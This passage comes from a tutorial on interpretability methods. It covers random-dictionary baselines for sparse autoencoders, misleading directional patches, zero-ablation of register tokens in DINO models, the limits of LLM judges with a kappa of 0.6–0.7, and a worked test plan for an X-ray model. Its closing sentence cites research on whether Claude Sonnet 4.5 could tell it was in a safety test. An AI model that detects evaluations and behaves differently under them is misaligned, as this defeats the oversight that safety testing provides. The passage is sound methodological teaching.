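An SAE can beat a random dictionary and still not be the best tool. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) tested 15 dictionaries for steering. All beat a random direction of equal size, but 13 did worse than a simple difference between two averages.

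The choice of score matters as well. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) found that the usual quality measures for SAEs on SigLIP and two other image encoders did not correlate with one another or with an automatic interpretability score that they had validated in a user study. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited SAEBench, the standard set of tests for SAEs on language models, and concluded that researchers should stop using two of its measures. Before using a score to rank SAEs, it is worth checking that it can separate a trained SAE from a random one.

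### Directions that open an unused pathway

Researchers often patch a single direction to show that it carries a concept. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can change the output through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. If $h_A$ and $h_B$ are the hidden states from two runs and $v$ is a direction of length 1, copying only that direction from run A into run B gives

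$$h'=h_B+\big((h_A-h_B)\cdot v\big)\,v$$

Suppose a layer's hidden state has two numbers, and is (1, 0) for a happy picture and (−1, 0) for a sad one. The first number has no effect on later layers, but raising the second makes the text more cheerful. The second number is 0 for every picture, so this layer normally has no influence on the mood of the text. The table shows what happens when a researcher copies different parts of the happy picture's state into the model's run on the sad picture.

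| Part copied | New state | Effect on mood |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Along (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Along (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Along (0.71, 0.71) | (0, 1) | +1 |
| Along (0.71, −0.71) | (0, −1) | −1 |

The diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71) appears to carry happiness, but the two pictures differ along it only because of the first number, and it affects the text only because of the second. Copying the value along this direction produces the state (0, 1), which no picture produces.

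Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in the language model GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences in which John gives something to Mary, and the right name was "Mary", not "John". Patching one learned direction inside layer 8 reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, whereas copying all the activations at the same place slightly increased it. When the researchers removed the part of the direction that later weights ignore, the reduction shrank to 13.5%.

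Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected that this removal test can reject a correct direction. Their example is a toy network from the original paper, which turns an input $x$ into the hidden state $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs twice the second number plus the third. The third number carries the signal, so (0, 0, 1) is the correct direction. Copying the value along this direction from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. When the part of the direction that doesn't affect the output is removed, the same patch changes the output only from 1 to 1.8, a fifth of the original change.

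The reply calls the phenomenon a fact about the geometry of representations, not an illusion. It also calls the evidence from GPT-2 weak, because patches in layers of this kind changed at most 4.2% of the model's answers. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a partial shift still matters, since several components may contribute to one answer. Atticus Geiger co-authored both the reply and the version that Makelov and colleagues published in 2024.

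The objection to the removal test is sound, but it doesn't explain why copying the whole layer did not weaken the preference. Two real contributions could cancel out, as the diagonal directions do in the toy example, though Makelov and colleagues think this is unlikely to happen in so many layers.

In *Whose Effect Is It?* (November 2026), Tanyel and Ayvaz adopted the whole-state comparison as their general reference. They prove that, for small changes, the effects of patching perpendicular parts add up to the effect of patching the whole. In the toy example, +1 and −1 add up to 0. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the remainder has the opposite effect.

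Many methods train a direction to maximise its effect, which favours such parts. In the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B, a direction trained this way on the state just before the output changed the answer three times as much as replacing the whole state did. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained directions to match the effect of replacing the whole state, most of the excess disappeared, and this held across 14 models. Steering vectors computed as differences between averages, like those of Zeng and colleagues, aren't trained to maximise an effect, so they are less likely to act through such a pathway.

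### Zero as a replacement value

To test whether a model depends on certain activations, researchers often set them to zero, but those activations may never be zero in normal use. Suppose an activation always lies between 9 and 11, and the next layer subtracts 10 from it, so the result normally lies between −1 and 1. Replacing the activation with its average of 10 gives 0, while replacing it with zero gives −10, which can disrupt every later layer.

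Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026), in *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, measured this effect for register tokens. These are extra tokens that some image encoders process alongside the patches, and they hold information about the image as a whole. They replaced the registers after every layer in small versions of DINOv2 and DINOv3, then tested the models on classification and segmentation, which assigns each part of an image to a category.

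| Replacement for the registers | DINOv2, classification | DINOv3, classification | DINOv3, segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 62.0% | 78.5% |
| Zeros | 48.4% | 25.4% | 47.6% |
| Average over many images | 67.0% | 62.1% | 78.6% |
| Noise with the usual mean and variance | 67.0% | 62.0% | 78.6% |
| Registers from other images | 67.8% | 62.0% | 78.6% |

The other replacements show that DINOv3 needs ordinary register values but not the ones that belong to the image. Zeroing alone would suggest that it depends heavily on image-specific information in the registers. Larger versions of both models gave the same pattern. Setting four random patch tokens to zero in the small models reduced performance by at most 1 percentage point, so the harm depends on which tokens are zeroed.

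These tests used the encoders without further training, and fine-tuned models might use the registers differently. Replacement with an average is also a narrower test than deletion, because it keeps whatever is constant across images. For visual tokens in a vision-language model, tokens from another image at the same positions are usually a better replacement than zeros.

### Automatic judges with a kappa of 0.6 to 0.7

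Many of the percentages in this field come from a language model acting as judge. Researchers check the judge against people and report Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of cases in which they agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. In the LatentLens study, GPT-5 agreed with people in 84% of cases, with a kappa of 0.68. The following invented table for 1,000 labels gives the same two figures.

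| | People: label fits | People: label doesn't fit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: label fits | 460 | 120 | 580 |
| Judge: label doesn't fit | 40 | 380 | 420 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

The judge and the people agree on 840 of the 1,000 labels: both accept 460 and both reject 380. The judge accepts 58% of the labels and people accept 50%, so chance agreement is 0.58 × 0.5 + 0.42 × 0.5 = 0.5, and kappa is (0.84 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.68. People reject 120 of the 580 labels the judge accepts, or about one in five.

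This judge accepts 92% of good labels and 24% of bad ones. If $q$ is the true share of good labels, it reports

$$0.92\,q+0.24\,(1-q)=0.24+0.68\,q$$

A lens that produced only bad labels would still score 24%. If one lens truly gets 10% of its labels right and another 60%, the judge would score them at about 31% and 65%, which preserves their order but shrinks the difference from 50 points to 34.

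Small differences are much less trustworthy, because the judge's errors may depend on the method. Suppose two lenses are both right half the time, but one tends to return vague words such as "background", and the judge accepts 40% of its bad labels compared with 24% of the other's. The first lens scores 66% and the second 58%, although people would rate them equally. A kappa between 0.6 and 0.7 is therefore enough to support a large average difference between methods, but not a difference of a few points or a verdict on a single label.

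Kappa also depends on the share of labels that are good. If the error rates stay the same but only 100 of 1,000 labels are good, the judge accepts 92 good labels and 216 bad ones. Kappa drops to 0.35, and 70% of the accepted labels are bad. Researchers who apply a judge to a weaker method or an unfamiliar kind of image should check the judge again on that material and publish the whole table, not just kappa.

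### Testing one medical claim

Suppose a company says its vision-language model for X-rays links the word "fracture" to the broken part of the bone. A researcher has 200 X-rays of broken wrists, on which radiologists have outlined the break, and 200 of healthy wrists.

| Test | Control | Result that would refute the claim at this step |
|---|---|---|
| A lens labels visual tokens inside the outline "fracture" | The same positions in healthy wrists; the same lens on a model with random weights | The label is just as common in either control |
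| An SAE feature, chosen on half of the X-rays, locates breaks in the other half | The best feature from a random dictionary, chosen in the same way | The random feature locates them equally well |
| An automatic judge finds that the model's descriptions of the break fit the X-rays | Descriptions swapped between patients; radiologists' verdicts on a sample | The judge accepts swapped descriptions equally often |
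| Tokens from a healthy wrist replace those inside the outline, and the answer changes to "no fracture" | The same number of healthy tokens in another part of the image | The answer changes equally often |
| Copying only the "fracture" direction into a healthy wrist changes the answer to "fracture" | Copying the whole visual tokens | The direction changes the answer but the whole tokens don't |

If the lens or the SAE fails, the model may still use the region in a form that these tools can't detect. The replacement test checks the claim more directly. If replacing the outlined tokens changes 130 of 200 answers and replacing tokens elsewhere changes 12, the model depends on something in or near the break. If the figures are 130 and 120, replacing tokens disrupts the model almost as often wherever they are.

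If they are 5 and 4, the result is ambiguous, because patches exchange information inside the image encoder and other tokens may already represent the break. The researcher should then edit the X-ray itself, for example by pasting in the same area from an image taken before the injury. If the answer still doesn't change, the model isn't relying on that area.

A model that passes every test may still have learned the wrong thing. Broken wrists are often in plaster, so the outlined area may contain part of a cast. X-rays of healed wrists still in casts would reveal this mistake. If the model labels these "fracture" too, it has linked the word to the plaster.

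A radiologist might use such a link to decide whether to trust the model's answer. AI companies also use readings of internal activity to check their own models. The talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* cites Anthropic's research on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell that it was in a safety test.
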